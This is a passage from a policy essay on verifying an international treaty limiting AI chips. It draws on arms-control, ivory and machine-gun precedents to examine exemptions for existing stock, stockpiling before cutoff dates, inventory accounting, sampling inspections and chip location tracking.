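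Buyers and customs officers usually cannot tell the age of ivory by looking at it. A dealer with papers for old stock can sell a piece, replace it with one from a recently killed elephant and use the same papers again. Scientists can often detect this with radiocarbon dating, because nuclear tests in the 1950s and 1960s raised radiocarbon levels in the tissue of animals that lived afterwards. Researchers who dated ivory on sale in Europe found pieces from elephants killed after the 1989 ban. Some new ivory was therefore sold as old, although they tested too few pieces to show how often this happened, and much illegal ivory is traded without papers. Hong Kong ended nearly all local trade in old stock at the end of 2021.

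### Machine guns

The United States has required owners to register machine guns since 1934. Congress closed the register to new civilian guns in 1986. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transfer and possession of machine guns* now forbids anyone to own or transfer a machine gun, except those lawfully possessed before 19 May 1986 and those held by or under the authority of federal, state or local government. Owners may sell an old registered gun if the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) approves.

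Under this system, police don't have to work out how old a civilian's machine gun is. If its serial number is missing from the register, the gun is illegal even if it dates from 1950. The owner has to show that the gun is exempt, whereas with ivory the authorities may struggle to prove that a piece is new.

The number of old guns has hardly fallen. In November 2007 the register contained 182,619 machine guns that civilians could buy and sell, according to Brown's trade magazine article *182,619*. SaysUncle's *NFRTR data* (2019) gives a later count of 175,977, obtained through a records request. That is a fall of less than 4 percent in about eleven years. Machine guns last for decades, and owners can replace most parts as long as they keep the registered one. Owners also have a strong reason to repair them, because the fixed supply means many sell for tens of thousands of dollars.

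The government exception has allowed far more guns onto the register than there are old civilian guns. SaysUncle lists 297,667 machine guns from after the cutoff, which only public bodies and certain licensed businesses may hold. This count leaves out the federal arsenal, because the 1934 law requires a register only of weapons outside the US government's control, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *National Firearms Registration and Transfer Record* (2007).

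The public totals are also hard to reconcile. SaysUncle's three categories add up to about 491,000 guns, but ATF's *National Firearms Act Registered Weapons by State* (2019) gives 699,977. The difference may come from the date of the records request or from categories the request left out. Inspectors who compared a state's chip declaration with its other records would probably find similar discrepancies, even if the state was honest.

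### How the rules differed

| Stock | Could officials tell old from new? | Could owners replace old items? | Who gained from the treatment of existing stock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Yes, from a list of names | Yes, usually after 20 years and within a cap | The largest navies, though they also scrapped the most |
| Nuclear material | Only with access to the material | Not from new production, under the proposed ban | States with large stocks |
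| Chemical weapons | Unnecessary, except for weapons from before 1947 | No | Mostly states with old weapons that no longer worked |
| Ivory | Not by eye, but often with a laboratory test | Not legally, though dealers could swap pieces | Dealers with documented old stock |
| Machine guns | Yes, from serial numbers | Most parts, but not the registered one | Existing owners and public bodies |

### Do these lessons apply to chips?

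The five powers at Washington kept 70 capital ships between them, while a compute treaty would have to cover millions of chips. A list that long would still be possible to keep, since the machine-gun register has hundreds of thousands of entries and most chips sit in large data centres that already keep inventories. Confirming that a chip is the one on the list would be harder. Existing chips lack a secure identity, so a state could put an old chip's serial number on a smuggled one, which nobody could do with a battleship. A list would still be better than an exemption based on the date of purchase, because inspectors could treat any unlisted chip as a violation, as police do with an unregistered gun.

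Chips also have more civilian uses than most weapons. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same GPUs can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. A treaty that destroyed every chip would therefore sacrifice far more civilian benefit than the Chemical Weapons Convention did.

But the convention also had to cover chemicals with peaceful uses, such as chlorine, which purifies water but can also kill people. Negotiators therefore defined a chemical weapon by its purpose, and required the types and quantities of chemicals a state keeps to fit the peaceful uses it claims. Each state may keep no more than one metric ton in total of sarin and the other chemicals on the most restricted list, for research, medicine and protection. A compute treaty could include a similar test of whether a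 military's declared work needs as many chips as it has. The result would be less certain, because a military could always claim to need spare capacity for a war.

Who bears the cost of giving up a stock depends on who owns it. The US government owned the battleships it scrapped, and it saved money by abandoning the rest of the building programme. Salmond thought the treaty's main purpose was to end a ruinously expensive competition. AI companies expect their chips to earn money, so they would probably ask for compensation or exemptions, as the ivory dealers did. Military chips are closer to the battleships in this respect, but governments currently want to buy more of them.

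Old chips also wear out faster than the other stocks. Plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons plutonium, has a half-life of about 24,000 years. If 9 percent of chips fail each year, a closed register would shrink in five months by as much as the machine-gun register did in about eleven years. The ban on replacing legacy items has had little effect on machine guns, but it would therefore work much better for chips if inspectors could stop owners from swapping in new ones. Unlike old machine guns, however, the remaining chips could become more dangerous as algorithms improved.

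A compute treaty's rules would also need more frequent revision than those of the Washington treaty, which scheduled a conference on technical developments after eight years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of change in AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months, so four or more cycles could pass before a review on that schedule.

Unequal stocks would probably cause a worse dispute over chips than they did over battleships. At the end of 2025, the largest American companies owned about 15.7 million H100e, almost nine times China's 1.8 million from official purchases and smuggling. If both countries kept their existing chips and a treaty tightly capped new production, China could make Pakistan's argument. To reach the five-to-three ratio that Japan reluctantly accepted in 1922, the United States would have to give up 12.7 million H100e, or about 80 percent of those companies' chips. No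 American government seems likely to agree to that. Negotiators might instead let China add monitored chips, or offer it something unrelated to chips, as the 1922 negotiators did for Japan by limiting Pacific bases. China's position would differ from Pakistan's because American chips would wear out, but under a strict production cap the ratio between the two stocks might hardly change.

States shifted from battleships to cruisers and carriers, and a treaty that counted only data-centre accelerators would similarly encourage them to build clusters from gaming GPUs or spend more on algorithms. MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by defining AI chips broadly and restricting research, which makes it much more intrusive than the Washington treaty.

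The machine-gun register shows most clearly how an exemption for military chips could grow without limit. Its exemption for old guns covers a fixed set of serial numbers, which has slowly shrunk, but its exemption for government covers whatever public bodies choose to acquire. If a compute treaty had to exempt military chips, it could limit the damage by exempting only those on a list that closes at the cutoff date and requiring the armed forces to register every chip they buy afterwards.

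## What happens between the announcement of a treaty and its entry into force?

If governments expect a treaty to exempt existing chips, they have a reason to buy as many as they can before the cutoff date, and international law does little to stop them. The Soviet Union moved about 57,000 tanks, guns and armoured vehicles out of the area covered by a European arms treaty before signing it in 1990. Chinese companies have rushed to order chips before several rounds of American export controls. An early cutoff date would remove the reward for stockpiling openly, but it would not stop a state that planned to hide its chips.

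### Why buyers would hurry

The treaty's monitoring requirements apply only to chips bought after the cutoff. An army that was going to buy chips anyway can avoid monitoring by buying them earlier, which is fairly cheap. Suppose an H100-equivalent costs $20,000, computing power gets 30 percent cheaper each year and interest is 5 percent. Buying a year early then costs about $7,000 extra per H100-equivalent, or $350 million for 50,000 of them. A large defence ministry could afford that, and would be more willing to pay it if it thought its rival was doing the same.

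The rush could last a long time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took 20 months to go from signature to entry into force, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years. Even if chip sales stayed at their late-2025 level of about 4.5 million H100e a quarter, 20 months would add 30 million H100e, more than the total world stock at the end of 2025.

Even a treaty with no exemption, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, has a milder version of the same problem, because chips made before tracking began are the easiest to hide.

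### Four possible cutoff dates

Suppose a state has 1 million H100e when talks begin and buys another 50,000 a month. The talks last 20 months, the state ratifies ten months after signing, and the treaty enters into force ten months after that. The table shows how many chips would be exempt under each cutoff date, both at this rate and if the state doubled its purchases once talks began.

| Cutoff date | Exempt at the normal pace (H100e) | Exempt if purchases double (H100e) | Main weakness |
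|---|---|---|---|
| Start of talks | 1 million | 1 million | Nobody counted the chips on that day |
| Signature | 2 million | 3 million | States can stockpile throughout the talks |
| Each state's ratification | 2.5 million | 4 million | States that ratify late can exempt more |
| Entry into force | 3 million | 5 million | One slow state can extend the rush for everyone |

The start of talks is the only date in the table that gives no reward for buying chips during the negotiations. But a state would have to show years later what it owned on that day, using purchase records that a military might refuse to release. Companies that bought chips legally during the talks would lose an exemption they might have counted on. Governments would also have to agree on when talks began, which may not be obvious when officials meet informally for months beforehand.

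A cutoff at signature is easier to identify, and states could exchange inventories on the same day. A cutoff at each state's ratification is probably the worst choice because it lets a state pick its own date. The ivory trade had a similar problem when countries that joined CITES late could claim exemptions for more of their stock. A cutoff at entry into force gives every member the same date but also the most time to buy chips.

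### What the law of treaties requires

The general rules come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which took more than ten years to enter into force. China has joined it. The United States signed it but never ratified it, although American officials treat many of its rules as customary law that binds all states.

Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has ratified has the same duty while it waits for the treaty to enter into force, provided the wait is not unduly long.

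Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges signatories not to defeat a treaty's purpose before it enters into force, but this would not necessarily stop them from buying chips. If a treaty capped each country's total stock, tripling that stock after signing would arguably defeat its purpose. If the treaty only limited training runs, a state could say that it was buying chips for permitted work. Article 18 does not apply during the talks, before a state has signed. A signatory can also end its duty by announcing that it will not ratify, and keep the chips it has bought.

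Under Article 28, a treaty does not bind a state for acts that took place, or situations that ended, before the treaty entered into force for that state, unless the parties intend otherwise. A training run that finished a month before entry into force would therefore not violate the treaty.

If an owner still holds chips when the treaty takes effect, their possession is a continuing situation, and a rule requiring the owner to declare them applies to the present. Article 28 therefore gives old chips no automatic exemption. Negotiators may also set an earlier cutoff, since the article allows them to agree on retroactive rules. The obstacles to an early date are political and practical rather than legal.

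### Soviet tanks beyond the Urals

NATO and the Warsaw Pact opened talks on conventional forces in March 1989. Twenty months later, their 22 members signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces and 30,000 armoured combat vehicles between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, along with some aircraft and helicopters. States had to destroy or convert most of the excess, but only if it was inside that area.

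The *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) gives Moscow's own count of what it moved east of the Urals between January 1989 and signature.

| | Moved | Sent to units in the east | Stored or used for repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 16,400 | 8,000 | 8,400 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 15,900 | 11,200 | 4,700 |
| Artillery pieces | 25,000 | 1,600 | 23,400 |
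| Total | 57,300 | 20,800 | 36,500 |

The transfers were legal, since nobody had signed the treaty yet. They were also public knowledge, because the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported on them about a week before the signing. The Soviet Union was already leaving Eastern Europe and had promised in 1988 to cut its forces, so much of the equipment would have moved without a treaty. But the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) concluded that the Soviet military was partly trying to avoid destroying it. American officials had predicted that the treaty would make Moscow eliminate some 100,000 pieces of equipment, but the actual requirement was about 23,000.

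The transfers also made the baseline harder to check. When states exchanged inventories the day before signing, American officials thought the Soviet figures were between 20,000 and 40,000 items too low. The number of Soviet sites open to inspection had fallen from about 1,500 to under 1,000. American intelligence agencies could see when equipment arrived in the east but often could not tell when it had left the west. They estimated that about 3,000 undeclared items were still west of the Urals on the day of signature. Other observers put the total as high as 18,000, a figure the agencies could neither confirm nor rule out.

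Moscow had also reassigned equipment to units that it said the treaty did not cover, such as naval infantry and coastal defence. After the Soviet Union corrected its data, almost 5,500 items were in dispute, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, an American account of the settlement. A state might similarly reassign chips to military use if a compute treaty exempted military ones. Other members found loopholes too. The treaty exempted equipment awaiting export, and Czechoslovakia sharply increased its export plans, to about 5,560 items, in the 90 days that states had to revise their figures.

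The other signatories had strong leverage because they had not yet ratified the treaty. Several, including the United States, held back until the Soviet Union settled both disputes on 14 June 1991. On the reassigned units, it accepted a legally binding duty to cap their equipment at the level on the day of signature and to eliminate another 3,738 items to compensate. Half of those cuts could take place beyond the Urals.

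The settlement for the equipment already in the east was weaker. The Soviet Union made a political pledge to destroy or convert at least 14,500 items by the end of 1995, about a quarter of what it had moved. It also promised to disclose where it stored the equipment and not to build a strategic reserve from it. Other countries could look for visible evidence of destruction but had no right to inspect. Russia inherited the pledge and announced six weeks before the deadline that it could not afford to finish on time. The members accepted a new deadline of 2000.

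NATO could accept this result because distance made the tanks less dangerous. Its supreme commander in Europe thought it would take months to mobilise and train forces using the equipment east of the Urals. A Russian general later played down the threat by saying that the weather had ruined the equipment. Distance and weather would not offer the same reassurance about chips, which can train a model just as well in Siberia as in Moscow and would probably be kept indoors.

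The Senate Foreign Relations Committee thought the only practical alternative had been to negotiate faster, which would have given Moscow less time to move equipment. It still recommended ratification because the treaty required large Soviet cuts and might not require the United States to destroy anything.

### Chip buying before export controls

American export controls resemble a treaty with a full exemption for existing chips. They stop new sales to China, but a company that received its chips before the rules changed can keep using them. Buyers have responded by ordering chips before new restrictions take effect, although ordinary demand explains part of those orders.

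The United States first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, and Nvidia designed a slower model for China, the A800, to comply. By August 2023, Chinese companies feared that the A800 would be restricted too. Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, according to Data Center Dynamics, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year and $4 billion of chips for 2024. Nvidia's explanation was that internet companies spend billions on data centres every year and often order many months ahead (Qian, 2023, *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*).

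The fear was justified. In October 2023, the United States announced rules covering the A800 that would take effect after 30 days. Nvidia tried to use those 30 days to deliver chips that customers had ordered for 2024, but within about a week the government told it that the rules applied immediately, according to Fortune (2023). Shortening the notice period presumably kept many chips out of China.

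Buyers stockpiled components as well. Yang, Potkin and Freifeld (2024) reported in *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* that Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups had been buying more of Samsung's high-bandwidth memory since early 2024. China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of the year. The United States did not restrict the memory until December. A treaty that counted only finished accelerators would miss such a reserve, which a country with its own chip factories could later turn into new accelerators.

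The largest rush was for the H20, the even slower chip that Nvidia made for China after the 2023 rules. Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about 1 million in 2024 for around $12 billion (Fortune, 2025). Liu reported in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025. That was more than five times the average quarterly sales in 2024.

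Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* reports that the three companies began preparing in 2024 for a possible ban. They asked Nvidia to deliver about 1 million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025. Washington imposed a licence requirement in April, after Nvidia had shipped only several billion dollars' worth.

Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the ban, or about 220,000 H100 equivalents. Subtracting the $12 billion from 2024 leaves about $6 billion for the first three and a half months of 2025. Deliveries therefore ran at less than twice the previous year's pace, even though orders had risen more than fivefold, because Nvidia could not make and ship the chips that quickly. The same bottleneck would slow a rush to buy chips before a treaty. But governments would have years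 to prepare rather than months, and could outbid civilian customers or requisition their chips.

The surge in H20 orders came partly from fear of a ban and partly from the success of DeepSeek's models in January 2025, which led many Chinese companies to want more computing power. Fortune attributes the orders mainly to DeepSeek's success, but nobody has separated the two effects. The episode shows that large buyers notice a coming restriction months ahead and act on it, though because these buyers were companies, it does not show what armed forces would do.

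Closing the legal route also sent some buyers to smugglers, who moved more than $1 billion worth of chips between April and July 2025, according to a Financial Times report that Epoch AI cites.

### How negotiators could limit the rush

Governments could set an early cutoff by announcing on the first day of talks that no chip acquired from then on would qualify for an exemption. Finance ministries do something similar when they make a tax change effective from the day they announce it. Little would be lost if the talks failed, but an early cutoff works only on owners who intend to declare their chips, because the date makes no difference to a state that plans to hide them.

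States could make a standstill pledge, promising not to add to their stocks while they negotiate. When the CFE members signed their treaty, they also declared that they would not increase their authorised troop numbers during the follow-up talks. A complete standstill on chips would halt an industry that sells millions of H100e every quarter, and it would lock in the American lead, so neither Washington nor Beijing would find it attractive. A pledge that covered only military purchases would be less disruptive, but governments could let contractors buy the chips instead. Under either pledge, nobody would have the right to check compliance.

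A government can start recording where its rival's chips are without a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification as locating chips at an initial point in time and then making sure they stay monitored. It lists tracking existing chips among the measures that have to start early. The confusion over Soviet tanks supports this, since Washington would have had a better baseline if it had known when each shipment left. But a government that challenges a declaration may have to reveal how it knows the declaration is false, and evidence of spying could damage the talks.

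**Provisional application.** States can agree to apply parts of a treaty before it enters into force. Under the CFE treaty's *Protocol on the Provisional Application of Certain Provisions* (1990), states began exchanging information at signature, and the group that handled disputes began work then too. The protocol lasted 12 months unless all the members extended it, and it would end early if any state announced that it would not join. Inspections did not start until July 1992, 20 months after signature. A compute treaty could also use provisional application to require baseline declarations at signature, but a state could collect everyone else's declarations and then decline to join. American presidents might also struggle to impose inspections on private companies before Congress had acted.

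Negotiators could also stage the deadlines so that the largest sites, which matter most, register first. A single deadline has to allow enough time for the smallest sites, as the 120 days in the institute's draft do, and the largest could complete several prohibited training runs in that time. Under the alternative timetable in the draft's appendix, the largest clusters would register on the first day and the smallest not until the second year.

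Scher and colleagues themselves object that staging the deadlines gives states more chances to hide chips. A military with 50,000 H100e, for example, could avoid the first-day deadline, for clusters above 10,000 H100e, by splitting its chips among five sites. Fifty sites would avoid the day-10 deadline, and 500 would avoid the one on day 100. A site with 1,000 H100e could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, well before day 100, and one with 100 H100e could reach it in just under ten months, before the second year began. But each further delay requires ten times as many sites, and more people who know about them.

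States could avoid much of this problem by phasing in only the inspections. On the first day, they would declare every cluster and stop moving chips. Inspectors would then visit the largest sites first. Failing to declare a cluster of any size would be a violation from the start. But hurried declarations would contain many honest mistakes, so states would need a short period to correct them. A state that had hidden chips could use the same period to declare any that it thought its rivals had found.

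## How could inspectors check a declared stockpile?

Inspectors could check most of a declared stockpile with lists, sales records, physical counts, seals and cameras. If 1 percent of the entries were false, about 300 random checks would probably find at least one of them. Showing that a state has declared everything is much harder. In a stockpile of 2 million chips, ordinary errors in sales records and loss estimates could hide 100,000 chips or more. The inspections in Iraq after 1991 showed that a state that destroys weapons without witnesses may be unable to prove that it did so.

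### From declaration to destruction

The process starts with a baseline declaration. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that owners declare their large clusters and what they use them for. Inspectors would then check that each declaration was correct and complete. A list of chips is less sensitive than a record of their use, because it contains no model weights or training methods.

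Inspectors would next compare the declared serial numbers with sales records. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of records from large chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq, and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Inspectors would need an explanation for any chip that is in the sales records but not the declaration, any serial number that appears at two sites, and any serial number the manufacturer never issued.

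Scher and colleagues expect that even classified government projects bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. They rate sales records as very useful for checking on other countries, even for clusters as small as 16 H100e. This rating seems optimistic for smuggled chips, because the manufacturer's records may end at a front company in a third country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a registry of uniquely identified chips, to which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. This would close the gap for new chips but not for existing ones, because nobody kept such a registry when they changed hands.

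Each side would also depend partly on records that the other side controls. Washington can ask Nvidia what it sold to Chinese customers, but Huawei's records are in China. Beijing would have a similar problem with Google, which designs TPUs mainly for its own data centres, so for most of them there is no outside buyer to confirm the numbers. TSMC makes chips for both Nvidia and Google, and inspectors could check those companies' records against its production records and against sales by suppliers of high-bandwidth memory. An H100 uses five stacks of this memory, so a company that bought 5 million stacks could have built about a million such chips.

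Inspectors would then visit the sites and count the chips. A stockpile of 1.9 million chips would fill about 26,000 racks holding 72 each, so opening every server would be impractical. Software can quickly read the serial numbers of running chips, but the host controls the computers and could make them report false numbers. Inspectors could collect the full list electronically, then open a random selection of servers and check the labels inside against it. They would also have to open some boxes of chips stored in warehouses.

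After the count, seals and cameras would keep the result valid. A seal on a rack or storeroom shows if someone has opened it, though it can't stop them. Scher and Thiergart propose pointing cameras at the chips and monitoring everything that passes through the building's entrances. The United States and the Soviet Union began monitoring the gates of each other's missile factories in 1988. In their 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart estimated that a registry and physical counts could be ready in less than a year, and joint monitoring of entrances in less than two. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gave physical inspection its highest readiness rating in April 2026, although inspections take a lot of labour and are not continuous.

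Changes to the stockpile after the declaration need their own records. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft requires transfer notices, which inspectors could use to check serial numbers at both ends of a move. Inspectors would also have to certify that broken chips were destroyed, about 470 a day if 9 percent of 1.9 million failed each year. Operators could collect the broken chips in sealed containers and destroy them in batches, so inspectors would not have to attend every day.

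### What the accounts can prove

Once inspectors have the declaration and the sales records, they can calculate how many chips are missing:

unexplained chips = acquired − declared − verified losses

Nuclear inspectors calculate a similar figure, called material unaccounted for. They often have to measure powders and liquids, which introduces errors even when the plant's operator is honest. Chips are easier to account for because people can count them one by one. Errors in the chip figure arise mainly because nobody was tracking the chips when their owners bought, resold or scrapped them.

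Suppose sales records suggest that a state acquired 2 million chips, give or take 100,000. The state declares 1.9 million, and inspectors accept that it lost about 60,000, give or take 20,000. That leaves 40,000 chips unexplained.

If the two errors are independent, their combined size is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(100,000² + 20,000²) ≈ 102,000

The number of missing chips could therefore plausibly be as high as 142,000. The lower end of the range is minus 62,000, which would mean the state had declared more chips than the records could account for, perhaps because it had honestly included some smuggled ones. If these margins are 95 percent ranges, an honest state would have a more than 20 percent chance of showing a gap of at least 40,000.

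The gap could hide a large cluster, though it doesn't prove that one exists. If the missing chips were H100s in one fast cluster, 40,000 of them could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 hours, and 142,000 could reach it in five hours.

Better sales records would help only up to a point. If they were accurate to within 10,000 chips, the combined error would fall to about 22,000, and a gap of 40,000 would be good evidence of a problem. But a state could still hide 20,000 chips within the error, enough to reach the limit in a day and a half. To notice 10,000 missing chips, inspectors would need to know both purchases and losses to within about 7,000, roughly a third of a percent of the purchases in this example. Accounting could never reveal a single missing cluster of 17 chips.

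The errors for a real country could be much larger. Epoch AI's range for the capacity smuggled into China is about 1.3 million H100e wide, so this part of China's acquisitions alone is far more uncertain than the whole hypothetical account. Accounting works better for a single owner with good import records. At the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, Nvidia found some 50,000 fewer GPUs than Megaspeed had imported. That gap is too large to dismiss as a clerical error, though it does not show where the chips went. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States and says it complies with export law, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

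Inspectors would need to keep a separate account for each chip model. If they added everything up in H100e, a state could remove 15 H100s from its declaration, add 100 H20s and still show the same total.

A state that knew its purchases were on record could also try to hide the gap by exaggerating its losses, or by declaring chips at one site while keeping them at another. Random checks are a good way to catch the second method.

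### Checking a random sample

Suppose a fraction *f* of the entries in a declaration are false and inspectors check *n* entries at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − *f* of landing on a true entry, so the probability of finding at least one false entry is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the entries are false, inspectors who check 300 entries have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false one. The number of checks they need depends heavily on the share of false entries they want to be able to detect, but hardly on the size of the stockpile, as long as the sample is a small part of it.

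| Share of entries that are false | False entries among 1.9 million | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 190,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 19,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,900 | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 190 | About 30,000 |

Three hundred checks cost little compared with a stockpile worth tens of billions of dollars. But 1 percent of this stockpile is 19,000 chips, so a treaty with a low training limit would need to detect smaller discrepancies, which would take thousands of checks.

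The formula holds only if inspectors, not the host, choose which chips to check and always recognise a false entry. If they noticed only half of the false entries they checked, they would need about 600 checks instead of 300. They would also have to prevent the host from moving chips to whichever site they were about to inspect, which is one reason for seals and transfer notices.

To limit travel, inspectors would rather check 100 chips at each of three sites than 300 chips scattered across the country. But if the state had 100 sites of equal size and all the false entries belonged to one of them, a visit to three random sites would have only a 3 percent chance of including that site, however many chips the inspectors examined. They would have to visit many sites briefly, or get a quick count from every site before choosing where to look more closely.

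Finding a false entry would not prove that the state cheated. If honest mistakes affected half a percent of entries, 300 checks would have a 78 percent chance of finding at least one. Inspectors would have to ask for an explanation and see whether the errors followed a pattern, such as a whole row of racks missing from one military site.

Sampling the declaration tests only whether its entries are correct. Inspectors draw their sample from the state's own list, so they can't pick a chip that the state left out. A state could declare 1.9 million real chips, hide another 100,000 and pass every such check.

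Inspectors need a list that the state did not write to check whether its declaration is complete. They could draw serial numbers from a manufacturer's sales records and ask each buyer to produce the chip. Baker and colleagues describe a similar check, which traces the locations and owners of randomly sampled chips from the factory to destruction. Smuggled chips made up about 3 percent of the world stock by Epoch AI's median estimate, so a worldwide sample of 300 might include about nine of them. The recorded buyers would be unable to produce these chips, so inspectors would learn that many were missing but not who had them. The test would miss any chip that the manufacturer had left out of its sales records, and inspectors would have to search for undeclared sites to find those chips.

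### Reconstructing past holdings

In the early 1990s, nuclear and weapons inspectors in three countries had to work out what each government had made or bought before they arrived.

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret, then dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It declared its nuclear material that autumn, but did not admit to the bombs until March 1993. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) examined the operating records of the country's uranium enrichment plant, measured the remaining material and interviewed former workers. Their first calculations suggested that some uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, might be missing. After studying the plant's history more closely, they concluded in 1993 that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced. They found no sign that the inventory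 was incomplete, but did not claim to have proved it complete.

South Africa was an unusually favourable case because its government had decided to give up its bombs, let inspectors go almost anywhere and still had the plant's old records. Even so, the investigation took about two years.

North Korea declared in May 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb, in one operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples from its reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. Some plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so chemists could estimate when North Korea had separated it. The results pointed to several operations over several years. The plutonium also did not match the waste, which suggested that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared.

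The inspectors could not tell whether the missing amount was a few grams or several kilograms. They asked to visit two sites that seemed to contain undeclared waste, but North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal that June. In 1994 it unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed much of the remaining evidence about how it had run the reactor.

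Inspectors caught North Korea in a false statement because plutonium carries evidence of its history. Chips leave no comparable residue in a building, so chip inspectors would have to rely more on records outside the state's control, such as delivery records for servers, memory and cooling equipment.

A state can destroy the evidence inspectors need, as Iraq did after the 1991 Gulf War. The UN Security Council had ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and to destroy them under international supervision. Iraq handed over some of them, but in the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed many others and kept few usable records.

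In 1992, Iraq admitted that it had secretly destroyed some of its weapons, and UN inspectors had to reconstruct what had happened. They accounted for all but two of the 819 Scud missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union. The missiles were large and had serial numbers, so inspectors could compare deliveries with past launches and with wreckage they dug up. They had much less success with chemical and biological agents, which Iraq said it had poured away.

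One dispute was over Iraq's estimate of how many chemical bombs it had used between 1983 and 1988. Iraq said about 19,500, but an Iraqi air force document recorded about 13,000. That left some 6,500 bombs unexplained, which could have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. The chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council in February 2003 that the agent might exist, but that nobody should conclude from the discrepancy that it did. The United States and its allies invaded the next month, partly on the grounds that Iraq was hiding such weapons. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The group found only small numbers of old munitions.

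Iraq's accusers had reason to be suspicious, because its government had lied repeatedly and until 1995 had denied having a biological weapons programme. But Iraq had also destroyed the weapons in secret, and so lost the best way to show that it was later telling the truth.

The same could easily happen with scrapped chips. Armed forces often destroy computers that have handled secret data, and a shredded GPU reveals little about how many others were destroyed with it. If a military says it shredded 20,000 chips before the treaty, the waste has probably gone to a smelter. Inspectors could look for recyclers' receipts and for the manufacturer's records of faulty chips returned under warranty. These would confirm some of the losses, but probably not all.

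From the day talks begin, states could keep their broken chips so that inspectors can check the serial numbers years later. Storing dead hardware costs little. For chips that are already gone, a treaty would have to set a margin of error within which members agreed not to accuse each other of hiding chips. A dishonest state could then hide chips within that margin, but without one, an honest state with poor records might never be able to clear itself.

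### Can old chips be made trackable?

Inspectors would have less to reconstruct if existing chips could report their location. The best-developed method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a server at a known location sends a signal to a chip, which replies with proof of its identity. Engineers have demonstrated this on Nvidia's H100.

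No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server and cannot be in mainland China. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

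*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the software version of this check as near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. It cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart were more cautious and expected the software version to take two to four years. They worried that a state could extract the secret key a chip uses to prove its identity and put it in another machine at the declared site. That machine would then answer the check while the real chip worked somewhere else.

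Some of the necessary software already exists. In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed that the tool could show which country the chips were in, but did not say whether it would work against smuggling.

Firmware updates have a more basic weakness when a government owns the chips. The tracking works only if the owner installs the update, switches the chips on and connects them to a network. Chips boxed in a warehouse cannot be tracked this way, and armed forces keep many of their classified computers off the internet. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling the tracking software with important security patches to give owners a reason to install it, but they expect this to work mainly on individuals rather than state projects.

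A government could also try to break the chip's defences. Baker and colleagues describe the record of hardware security as mixed at best, and mention a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to defeat an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers can fix some firmware faults with updates, but usually cannot repair hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world now has many more chips.

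Another approach leaves the chip as it is and adds monitoring equipment around it. A network tap records a sample of the data passing between chips, and power meters show how heavily the chips are being used. Inspectors can compare both with the work the owner has declared. Baker and colleagues think engineers could fit some versions of this equipment to existing chips that are not themselves secure, although the methods for analysing the data still need research.

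Engineers could also fit old chips into the tamper-proof boxes described earlier. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a simple version that reports location would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. Inspectors would need physical access to each chip, so they would have to find it first.

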